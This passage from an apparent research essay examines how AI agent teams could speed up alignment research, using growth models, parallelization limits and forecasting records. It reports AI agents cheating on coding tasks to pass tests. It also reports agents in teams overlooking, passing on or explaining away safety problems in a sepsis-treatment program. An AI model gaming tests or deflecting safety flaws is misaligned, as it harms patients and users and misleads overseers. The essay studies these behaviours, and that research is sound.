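The findings suggest some easy precautions. A team could mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and remove rejected code from the shared record. Vaid has not yet tested removing rejected code, and doing so has a drawback, since agents also learn from failures. Recording why an attempt failed, without the code, might keep most of the benefit. Starting each task in a fresh session may also help. When a new agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated on the next problem if the first agent had seen an accepted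 cheat, and 32% if it had not. Within one continuous conversation, the figures were 70% and 32%.

The second problem is that each agent may assume that overall safety is another agent's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

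Programs written by teams of agents caught fewer cases than programs written by single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but at most 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A laboratory therefore cannot predict a team's behavior from tests of a single agent, or even of the same team on another task.

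Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the agents' records to find out why. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program or to notice that it would miss sick patients. Those that did notice were less likely to fix the problem and more likely to pass it on or explain it away, often because it lay outside their assigned part. Together, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. The link was much weaker on the news task.

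Adding reviewers did not reliably help, whether the programmers reviewed one another, the manager reviewed everyone, or each programmer had a separate reviewer. Even reviewers explicitly told to consider the safety of the whole program made no consistent difference. A group chat partly helped, but only with some models.

In the best remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and one agent became the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents with every model. On the news task, teams came close to that level with four models, but teams of Opus 4.6 agents remained 8 points short.

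The study used only Anthropic models, on tasks designed so that safety and business goals conflicted. "Safer" here means choosing safety over cost about as often as a single agent does, which differs from finding an error that everyone would recognise. Still, the pattern fits a risk in alignment research. Each agent might check its own experiment carefully while none checks whether the experiments together support the claim that a model is safe.

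A safety lead has to understand the whole project, so it could become a new bottleneck in a much larger team. Srinivasan and colleagues tested teams of at most about a dozen agents. A company could appoint a lead for each part of the research, but someone would still have to be responsible for how the parts fit together.

Before relying on agents as reviewers, a laboratory could measure how well they screen for errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a set of research papers while another tries to find them with the help of agents. The share of errors found and the number of false alarms would show whether the agents are closer to the weak screen or the strong one in the table above. The test would probably overstate the agents' ability, because the first team can plant only the kinds of error it can think of.

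## Diminishing returns in models of research growth

A thousand researchers achieve less than a thousand times as much as one because they duplicate ideas, must do some steps in sequence, and wait for slow reviews. Economists usually summarise these losses with a single exponent on the number of researchers. Many forecasts of AI progress also use such an exponent, and small changes in it can greatly change their results.

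### The growth equation

The standard equation goes back to the economist Charles Jones, who proposed a model of this kind in 1995:

g = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

- **g** is the growth rate of technology, so 0.1 means 10% a year.
- **A** is the level of technology. In models of AI progress it usually stands for the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, a company needs half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability.
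- **R** is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- **θ** is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.
- **λ** is the parallel exponent. If it is below 1, there are diminishing returns to working at the same time.
- **β** describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

Economists call the losses behind λ "stepping on toes". They arise because two research teams may make the same discovery, and the second copy is worth almost nothing, whereas a second identical factory doubles the number of cars made.

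The table shows how many times faster technology grows when a field adds researchers and nothing else changes.

| λ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 8 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 178 | 31,623 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Computer chips are the usual example of ideas getting harder to find. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971.

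If team sizes stay constant over time, β does not affect how much sooner a larger team reaches a given level of technology. Both teams face the same increasingly hard problems, but the larger team solves each one faster. If λ is 0.5, a team a thousand times as large needs about 1/32 of the time. But β does limit how much progress the larger team makes in a fixed period. Suppose β is 1 and technology initially grows by 10% a year. In ten years, the original team doubles the level of technology, while the larger team raises it 33-fold. If ideas did not get harder to find, the larger team would raise it by a factor of about 50 trillion.

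### When better software supplies its own researchers

More efficient AI software lets a company run more agents on the same processors. If AI does all the research and the number of agents grows in proportion to A, we can replace R with A in the equation (the constant of proportionality goes into θ):

g = θ × A^(λ − β)

Growth then speeds up as technology advances if λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 15%, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings would take less than eight years. Economists call this a singularity, or explosive growth. Real software would reach some physical limit first. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before.

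This condition applies only if AI does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers a company where a fixed number of people still do the tasks that AI cannot do. As A rises, the share of such tasks shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ), while the effective computing power for running agents grows as A^η. In the long run, research effort then grows as A^m, where m is the smaller of η and μ/(1 − σ). The elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of task, σ, is below 1. Growth accelerates only if λ × m is greater than β. If η is 1, μ is 0.2 and σ is 0.5, then m is 0.4. With the same λ and β as before, λ × m is 0.2, which is less than β, so growth slows, whereas it would accelerate if AI did all the research.

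*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to measure how close companies are to this threshold. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. By its calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Since coding agents appeared, each point has raised it by about 9%, though this figure seems to be rising. Both estimates are very uncertain.

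Other feedback loops could add to this one. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes the extra research that a richer economy can pay for. In its simulation, fully automating software research, with 5% automation elsewhere, leads to a singularity within six years.

Alignment research has no such loop, because a better method for supervising models does not by itself create more alignment researchers. Those agents come from progress in capabilities, and alignment competes with capabilities research for them. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) calculates what happens when a company moves some of its automated workforce to other uses, such as safety. Moving a constant share s only delays explosive growth, multiplying the time until it happens by (1 − s)^(−λ). If half the agents move, the wait is 23% longer when λ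 is 0.3 and 68% longer when λ is 0.75. To prevent explosive growth, the share would have to keep rising. With the paper's central values, it would need to be 47% when capabilities are ten times today's level and 85% when they are a thousand times that level.

With a low λ, moving agents to alignment therefore slows capabilities research less, but it also speeds up alignment research less. Suppose a company raises alignment's share of its agents from 1% to 50%, and λ is 0.5 in both fields. Alignment research becomes about seven times as fast, while capabilities research slows by 29%. If λ is 0.3 instead, alignment research becomes only about three times as fast, and capabilities research slows by 19%.

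### What the values of λ rest on

Historical growth rates provide little evidence about λ, because different values can fit the same history. Chip research, for example, increased 18-fold. If λ is 1, researchers do not get in each other's way, and the whole increase went into overcoming harder problems. If λ is 0.5, the increase multiplied useful effort by only 4.2, so the problems became 4.2 times as hard and crowding accounts for the rest.

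What such data can reveal is the ratio of λ to β. When technology grows at a steady rate, the extra effort must exactly offset the extra difficulty, and the equation gives:

λ/β = growth rate of technology ÷ growth rate of research effort

If technology has grown faster than research effort, the ratio of their growth rates is above 1 and fully automated research would accelerate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from such evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns in AI software. The central values in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* imply a ratio of about 1.4. The ratio for the American economy as a whole is about 0.3.

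Forecasters therefore have to get λ from somewhere else, and many assume it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that β was 3.1 for the economy between 1930 and 2015. That estimate assumes that λ is 1. The essay finds that if research effort grew fivefold every year for a decade, technology would improve about 50-fold, as much as in 300 years at the usual rate.

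We can repeat this calculation with other values of λ, changing β each time so that the ratio still fits the historical record:

| λ | β | Improvement in technology after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 55-fold |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | 37-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 17-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 4.5-fold |

All four rows fit the past equally well, but their forecasts differ by a factor of 12. The choice of λ matters much more when research effort grows fivefold than when it grows by about 4% a year, as it did in the past.

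Some forecasters choose λ by asking whether its implications sound reasonable. If λ is 0.4, a thousand researchers achieve as much as a hundred working 2.5 times as fast, which is plausible, but also only as much as one researcher working 16 times as fast, which is harder to believe. One forecaster who reasoned this way judged λ to be about 0.55 for the team sizes that matter most. The 0.4 example suggests that no single value may fit every team size.

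Experiments with agents offer more direct evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord analysed how the performance of agent swarms, large teams of agents working in parallel, changes with their size. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that Ord found four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to do equally well. Each therefore wrote half as many tokens as the single agent, and the team could finish in half the time. A speed-up of 2 from four agents means that λ is 0.5. More generally, using ten times as many agents improved performance as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between 0.48 and 0.70.

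The measurements in earlier sections give similar values if we convert them in the same way.

| Team | Result | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|
| Human open-source teams (Gote and colleagues) | Doubling the team raises output by 58% to 74% | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| Agent swarms (Ord) | Ten times the agents is worth 3 to 5 times the tokens | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Three agents writing a program (Anthropic) | 1.8 times as fast to a partial result | 0.54 |
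| Five agents writing a program (Anthropic) | 2.0 times as fast to a partial result | 0.43 |
| One to eight specialists, open-ended tasks (Zarov and colleagues) | Doubling the specialists raises the amount of code by 58% | 0.66 |

These figures measure different things, and none comes from alignment research. Most of the agent teams were also small, so applying the figures to a thousand agents would be a long extrapolation.

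Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but argues that they add much less to a team's ability to solve harder problems. Naam finds that the measured gains on harder problems shrink very quickly, may stop altogether, and fall far below what models of an intelligence explosion assume. Ord's result supports an exponent near 0.5 for tasks that one agent could finish given enough time. If Naam is right, that exponent could be much too high for tasks that a single agent would never finish. Alignment research probably includes both kinds of task.

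### Trammell's ceiling

For any λ above zero, the equation has the strange implication that adding enough people could speed up work by any amount. Suppose a team of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in a year. To double it in ten minutes, they would have to work 52,560 times as fast. With λ at 0.5, the equation implies that 2.8 billion times as many engineers could do it.

The factory example comes from *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), which uses it to argue that no number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double productivity that fast. They would have to find possible improvements, carry them out and test them, probably several times over. The usual models allow for diminishing returns, but they still assume that a field can absorb any number of researchers and that doubling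 them always speeds up progress by the same proportion.

Trammell proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer: the researchers themselves, or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide their work, coordinate it and put the results together. An accurate simulator of the factory would be an example, because it would let many engineers test changes at once. Software for running teams of agents is another. In the growth equation, we can represent this by replacing R with the smaller of R and P, where P is the largest number of researchers that a field can use productively at the moment:

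g = θ × min(R, P)^λ × A^(−β)

Suppose λ is 0.5 and P is 10,000. Ten thousand agents then make progress 100 times as fast as one agent. A million agents are no faster than ten thousand, although under the original equation they would be 1,000 times as fast as one agent.

Amdahl's law also sets a maximum speed-up, but it applies to a single project whose serial share never changes, whereas Trammell's ceiling can rise as tools improve. What happens after AI takes over research therefore depends on how quickly the ceiling rises, and Trammell distinguishes three cases.

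If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the ceiling never matters and the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly, but faster than steady growth requires, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough for steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

The earlier example, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, illustrates these cases numerically. The supply of agents doubles whenever A doubles. In the last two rows, the ceiling already limits the team.

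| Each time A doubles, the ceiling rises by a factor of | Effect on the growth rate |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | rises by 15% |
| 1.74 | rises by 7% |
| 1.52 | stays the same |

If the ceiling rises even more slowly, growth slows even though λ is greater than β. So historical estimates of λ/β can rule out an explosion if the ratio is below 1, but a ratio above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, in which case we could learn little about the ceiling from historical data.

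Trammell considers the objection that a company with enough processors could run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. There are too many possibilities for this to work. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models.

The ceiling for agents may nevertheless be much higher than for people. New agents can start with the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and context as existing ones, and they can share code, experiment logs and other machine-readable results without years of education. Trammell expects that replacing people with agents could therefore greatly increase how many can work together. But this increase happens only once, and a fast-growing population of agents could still reach the new ceiling.

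Automation can also speed up research without increasing the number of researchers. Each agent may become better at choosing experiments, and agents will presumably not leave to start rival companies. Trammell adds that developers may eventually make agents more varied in their thinking than people, though copies are much less varied today. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

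Some ceiling almost certainly exists, because no team can finish an experiment before it has run. Its height is the important question, and Trammell has no estimate of it. It should be higher for a search for unrelated security flaws than for an investigation in which each experiment depends on the last. Real teams probably lose efficiency gradually as they approach their ceiling, so a low λ measured in a small team may already include part of the ceiling's effect.

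### An experiment to find the ceiling

Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. Researchers could then see at what team size extra agents mostly duplicate work or add coordination overhead, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

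λ and β are hard to separate. Suppose that in one day, 10 agents cut training time by 20% and 100 agents cut it by 30%. The larger team may have wasted most of its effort, or it may have made the easy improvements in the first hour and spent the rest on hard ones.

Comparing how long each team takes to reach the same result would avoid this problem, because both teams would face the same difficulties. For example, one agent might need 80 hours to cut the training time by 20%.

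| Agents | Hours to reach a 20% cut | Speed-up | Speed-up if λ stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 64 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 256 | 9 | 8.9 | 16 |
| 1,024 | 9 | 8.9 | 32 |

In these invented results, λ is 0.5 up to 64 agents and the ceiling is around 80, so a study that stopped at 64 agents would have missed the ceiling. The researchers would also need to give each agent the same access to processors, or a shortage of computing power could look like a failure to coordinate. They could then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see whether the ceiling moves.

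The history of improvements to NanoGPT could provide further evidence. If two past improvements each work without the other, separate teams could have found them at the same time. If one works only after the other is in place, researchers probably had to find them in order.

Many parts of alignment research lack an automatic score like NanoGPT's. A similar experiment on weak-to-strong supervision would be more informative for alignment. On a fuzzy task, judges would have to agree on when two teams had reached the same result, and the time they took to decide would count toward the elapsed time.

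### From human researchers to copies of a model

Values of λ estimated from human research could be too low for agents, because some causes of diminishing returns among humans should shrink or disappear. A human field that grows quickly may have to recruit less able people, whereas copies of a model are all equally capable. Rival companies also repeat each other's experiments because they keep their results secret, while a laboratory can share every result with all its agents.

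The values estimated from human research could also be too high for automated researchers. Each additional person brings a different education and different intuitions, while the ideas of copies are correlated. Human research also grew slowly enough for tools and infrastructure to improve alongside it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes an average growth rate in research effort of 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015, which amounts to about a 36-fold increase. During that time, researchers gained computers, the internet and far better laboratories, which helped larger numbers of people work together. A company that increases its number of agents a thousandfold in a month has no such time to adapt, and may not have any more processors for their experiments.

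Which error is larger probably depends on the size of the increase. If a team grows from one agent to ten on work that divides well, easy copying and sharing may outweigh the lack of variety. If it grows to thousands of copies of one model, the human values of λ are more likely to be too optimistic. Even the small teams of agents in the table above have mostly had lower exponents than human open-source teams, so there is little reason yet to assume a higher λ for agents than for people.

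## What the limits imply for forecasts of alignment progress

Growth models use a single exponent for losses that a laboratory would have to fix in different ways. For example, a laboratory can't clear a queue of unread results by adding agents or speed up a slow training run by adding reviewers. A forecaster can account for these limits separately by dividing a project's elapsed time into parts and estimating how much faster each part is likely to become.

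### A combined calculation

Suppose that experiments which must run one after another take up 20% of a project's elapsed time, work that a team can divide takes 60%, and human review takes the other 20%. The laboratory multiplies its researchers by N, makes experiments e times as fast, and makes review r times as fast. Then:

new elapsed time = 0.2/e + 0.6/N^λ + 0.2/r

The speed-up is 1 divided by this number. With λ at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers get through the divisible work ten times as fast. The table gives each part as a percentage of the project's original elapsed time.

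| Change | Experiments | Divisible work | Review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 times the researchers | 20 | 6 | 20 | 46 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 times the researchers | 20 | 0.6 | 20 | 40.6 | 2.5 |
| 100 times the researchers, review 5 times as fast | 20 | 6 | 4 | 30 | 3.3 |
| The same, with experiments twice as fast | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 5.0 |

The first hundredfold increase in researchers saves 54% of the original time, and the second saves about 5% more. After that, adding researchers saves almost no more time, and the total speed-up cannot exceed 2.5 however many are added. Faster review saves three times as much time as the second hundredfold increase.

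λ matters much less here than in growth models. With a hundred times as many researchers, alignment research goes 1.8 times as fast if λ is 0.3 and 2.5 times as fast if λ is 1. Growth models apply λ to all research effort, so the effect of a small change compounds over the years, whereas here λ affects only the 60% of the work that can be divided among researchers.

The shares matter much more, and they are assumptions because nobody has measured them for a whole alignment project. The next table keeps λ at 0.5 and changes the shares to match different kinds of work.

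| Kind of project | Experiments / divisible / review | 100 times the researchers | 10,000 times | 100 times, review 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for unrelated flaws | 2 / 96 / 2 | 7.4 | 20 | 8.3 |
| Scored search for a training method, using small models | 10 / 85 / 5 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| The first example | 20 / 60 / 20 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Method that needs long training runs | 60 / 30 / 10 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
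| Safety assessment that people must judge | 20 / 30 / 50 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

The last two projects gain equally little from extra researchers, but for different reasons. Faster review more than doubles the speed-up of the safety assessment but hardly helps the project with long training runs. A laboratory that knows only that adding agents no longer helps can't tell whether review or training time is holding it back.

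The formula leaves out some things that would make the speed-up smaller. A larger team produces more for people to review and puts more demand on the same processors, so the other two parts may take longer as the divisible part gets shorter. The team may also reach Trammell's ceiling on useful parallel work.

Other factors the calculation leaves out would make the speed-up larger. Agents can think faster than the people they replace, which shortens the divisible work regardless of how many agents there are. People can also review one result while the next experiment runs. If all the review in the first example happened during experiments, a hundred times as many researchers would finish in 26% of the original time, a speed-up of 3.8.

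The formula also describes a single project, not a laboratory's total output.

### What laboratories have observed

Laboratories have published few estimates of how much AI speeds up their research, and these cover AI research in general, with no separate figure for alignment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though it found that AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

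Low use of AI does not explain the lack of acceleration. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) cites the same report as saying that AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI input rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September.

Amdahl's law can reconcile these findings. If writing code took up a fifth of a research project and agents did all of it instantly, the project would finish only 1.25 times as fast. In practice, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve made a key part of Gemini's software 23% faster in 2025, but this cut total training time by only about 1%. That part must have taken up about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

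A month after the report, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more positive. In an interview published on 29 November, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means that AI systems help researchers design, train and debug the next models. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

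Faisal points out that the interview included no figure for how much this had helped. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came from the newspaper's summary of what Kavukcuoglu said. Earlier in November, Kavukcuoglu had said that agents controlled only a slice of the computing power used to train the next generation of Gemini, and that people still decided the direction.

Both accounts could be accurate. The report's code figures end in September, before any of the four releases, so the pace may have changed since. AI can also contribute a lot to research while the pace stays steady. Suppose ideas get harder to find, so a laboratory needs 50% more research effort each year to keep progress steady. If staff numbers stay the same and agents supply the extra effort, the laboratory will measure no acceleration, even though its progress would have slowed without the agents.

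Faster releases can have causes other than automated research. A company may finish several versions of one model at about the same time and release them one after another. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on AI infrastructure this year, and some of the gains may come from the extra computing power.

OpenAI has published its agents' working hours and success rates, but neither measures a speed-up. So the best available evidence suggests a small effect on the overall pace up to September 2026, and possibly a larger one since.

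That is less than the 2.2 in the first example, which assumes that every added agent is as good as the researchers already there. Today's agents are not that good. Experts rejected both papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote. The observed speed-up should rise as agents improve, until experiments and review take up most of the remaining time.

### Why forecasts have mostly been too slow

The record of past AI forecasts is relevant to any prediction that some limit will hold AI back. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected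 within six months typically took six to 18 months.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
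| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still far too low. The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054, but it did so 21 months after the survey.

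Todd explains why his forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd therefore often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

The other reason is that, at the low end of a benchmark, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months reaches 32% after two years, but someone who expects it to gain two points every six months will predict 10%.

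Todd had also expected new insights to be a bottleneck. He thought AI would probably solve hard problems with known answers well before it had insights of its own, but the gap turned out to be small. The programmer Andrej Karpathy made a similar mistake. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he thought in October 2025 that useful agents were a decade away. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

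Predictions like these often fail because a limit applies only to a particular way of working, and people change how they work once the limit becomes a serious obstacle. Amdahl's formula was correct in 1967, but his estimate of the serial share did not hold for the programs that Gustafson ran two decades later. The calculation above has the same weakness, because a laboratory has every reason to reduce the 20% of its time that it spends waiting for reviewers.

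Todd's record is still weaker evidence against bottlenecks than it looks, because its misses are closer to one large miss than to a dozen independent ones. The forecasts all cover the same 18 months, so a single surprise, that the faster trend lasted, could have made most of them too low.

Forecasters have also been too optimistic about some things. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that the scenario's quantitative measures advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026. Todd puts it at 70% to 90% and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. Even this scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September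 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also still expect bottlenecks. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from fully automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. But they expect training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly than before, which would delay the transition further unless automated research makes up the difference.

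More importantly, these forecasts cover benchmarks, revenue and use, not how quickly researchers learn to make models safe. Feedback on benchmarks and products is quick, because most of the benchmarks are scored automatically and a company can test a product by selling it. Alignment research that improves a score may well surprise forecasters in the same way, but there is less reason to expect this of work that people must judge.

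Todd also agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, and they were right. Those effects, like human review, depend on how fast people and organisations change. But revenue also depends on customers, and it grew faster than expected, so dependence on people does not always mean slow progress.

A forecaster can allow for this record by giving each limit a probability of disappearing. Suppose an alignment programme would take six years at its old pace and has the shares in the first example. With a hundred times the researchers, it would take 2.8 years if review stays as slow as it is now, or 1.8 years if review becomes five times as fast. Someone who thinks the two equally likely should report both figures with their probabilities, because forecasting only 2.8 years means assuming that nobody will fix slow review, the most obvious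 problem.

### Alignment progress relative to capability progress

A forecast of alignment progress is of little use for judging safety without a forecast of capabilities progress. Suppose that, at the old pace, a laboratory needs five years to build a very capable model and six years to develop a reliable way to supervise it. The supervision method would be ready a year after the model. If both fields became twice as fast, the gap would shrink to six months, but no speed-up shared equally by both fields would close it. For the method to be ready in time, alignment's speed-up factor would have to be at least 1.2 times that of capabilities.

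The speed-ups will probably differ, because the fields divide their time differently. Suppose that human review takes 30% of the time in alignment and 10% in capabilities, that serial experiments take 20% in both, and that teams can divide the rest. With λ still at 0.5:

| Change | Method ready after | Model ready after | Method arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 years | 5.0 years | 12 months late |
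| 100 times the researchers in both fields | 3.3 years | 1.9 years | 17 months late |
| The same, with review 5 times as fast in both fields | 1.9 years | 1.5 years | 5 months late |
| The same, with faster review only in alignment | 1.9 years | 1.9 years | at about the same time |
| 100 times the researchers in alignment only | 3.3 years | 5.0 years | 20 months early |

In the second row, alignment research is 1.8 times as fast as before, yet the laboratory is worse off than if it had added no researchers. These shares are again invented, but the result holds whenever the same increase in researchers speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research by a large enough margin.

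Speeding up both fields equally can also do harm when alignment is ahead. If the method would have been ready a year before the model and both fields become ten times as fast, the margin shrinks to about five weeks, which is too short for an outside review that takes three months. The four Gemini 4 releases came 12 days apart on average, which left little time to apply the lessons of one release to the next.

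There are good reasons to expect alignment research to gain less from automated researchers than capabilities research will. More of its tasks are fuzzy, and some of its theoretical work may have to be done in sequence, as Soares argues. Skipping a review to save time is also more dangerous in alignment research because, as Bowkis and colleagues warn, an error in a safety assessment may be discovered too late.

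Alignment research is also at a disadvantage because some of it has to wait until the capability work is done. Researchers can develop methods on earlier models, but they can't test the finished model until it exists. If the final tests take two months, extra agents can shorten that time only if the tests can run in parallel.

There is also a strong case for expecting alignment to keep up with capabilities, because most of the limits apply to both fields. Capabilities researchers also wait for training runs, merge conflicting changes and compete for processors, and copies of a model are no more original when designing training methods than when designing safety tests. Much of what would relax these limits would help both fields. Trammell notes that faster chips would shorten the steps of a training run that cannot happen in parallel, and better tools for coordinating agents could help any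 kind of research.

Alignment research may even have an advantage in its experiments, because Chen and colleagues' agents could test their methods quickly on small models, whereas a new way of training the largest models eventually needs a test at full scale. The ten alignment failures in their study also show how much of the field researchers can now score. A few years ago, many people would have called some of these problems too vague to automate.

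These arguments apply to different parts of the field. Alignment work that can be scored should speed up about as much as capabilities research, and perhaps more where small models are enough. Work that ends in a human judgment should speed up less. A company needs both kinds of work before it can rely on a very capable model, and the slower kind has the larger effect on the total time.

For example, suppose a programme has two equally long stages, one scored and one judged. With a hundred times the researchers, the scored stage becomes 4.3 times as fast and the judged stage 1.4 times, as in the second table. The whole programme becomes only 2.1 times as fast, and would be only 2.7 times as fast even if the scored stage took no time. Alignment research as a whole is therefore likely to gain less than capabilities research from the same number of extra agents, unless supervision of fuzzy work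 improves.

That conclusion could reverse if a company gives most new agents to alignment, or speeds up its safety reviewers before its capabilities researchers.

### What a forecaster should track

Measuring each quantity below would replace an assumption in the calculations. A laboratory could collect most of these measurements from its own records.

- **Time to a fixed result.** How long do teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents take to reach the same result on the same alignment problem?
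- **Waiting time.** What share of a project's elapsed time do agents spend waiting for experiments that depend on one another, and what share waiting for a free processor? More processors fix only the second kind of waiting.
- **Review time.** How long does a finished result wait before someone accepts or rejects it, and is the queue growing?
- **Missed errors.** What share of deliberately planted errors do reviewers find? If review gets faster while this share falls, the laboratory is only checking less.
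- **Transfer.** How often does a method that works on a small model also work on the largest one?
- **Scored share.** How much of the work needed for a safety assessment has an automatic score that predicts what careful human judges would conclude?
- **Alignment's share of resources.** What fraction of agents, processors and expert reviewers works on alignment?
- **The margin before release.** How long before a model's release does the laboratory finish its safety assessment, and is that period shrinking?

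The share of code that AI writes and the number of models a company releases are easier to find, but they are poor substitutes. AI was already writing a large share of the code at Google DeepMind when the company found no significant acceleration.

Forecasters also need a measure of capabilities, and one scoring choice can greatly change the result. The nonprofit METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. These figures differ by more than four doublings, and the higher one is beyond the range in which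 METR considers its test reliable. A forecaster who counted cheating as failure for one model and as success for the next would see a huge leap in capabilities that may not have happened.

Limited access to company information also makes forecasting harder. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post, and companies rarely publish their review queues or the share of processors they give to alignment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes guidance on analysing how much automation speeds up the growth of capabilities inside a company. An outside assessor who already has the records for that analysis could also run it for alignment projects, then publish the ratio of the two speed-ups without revealing what the projects were about.
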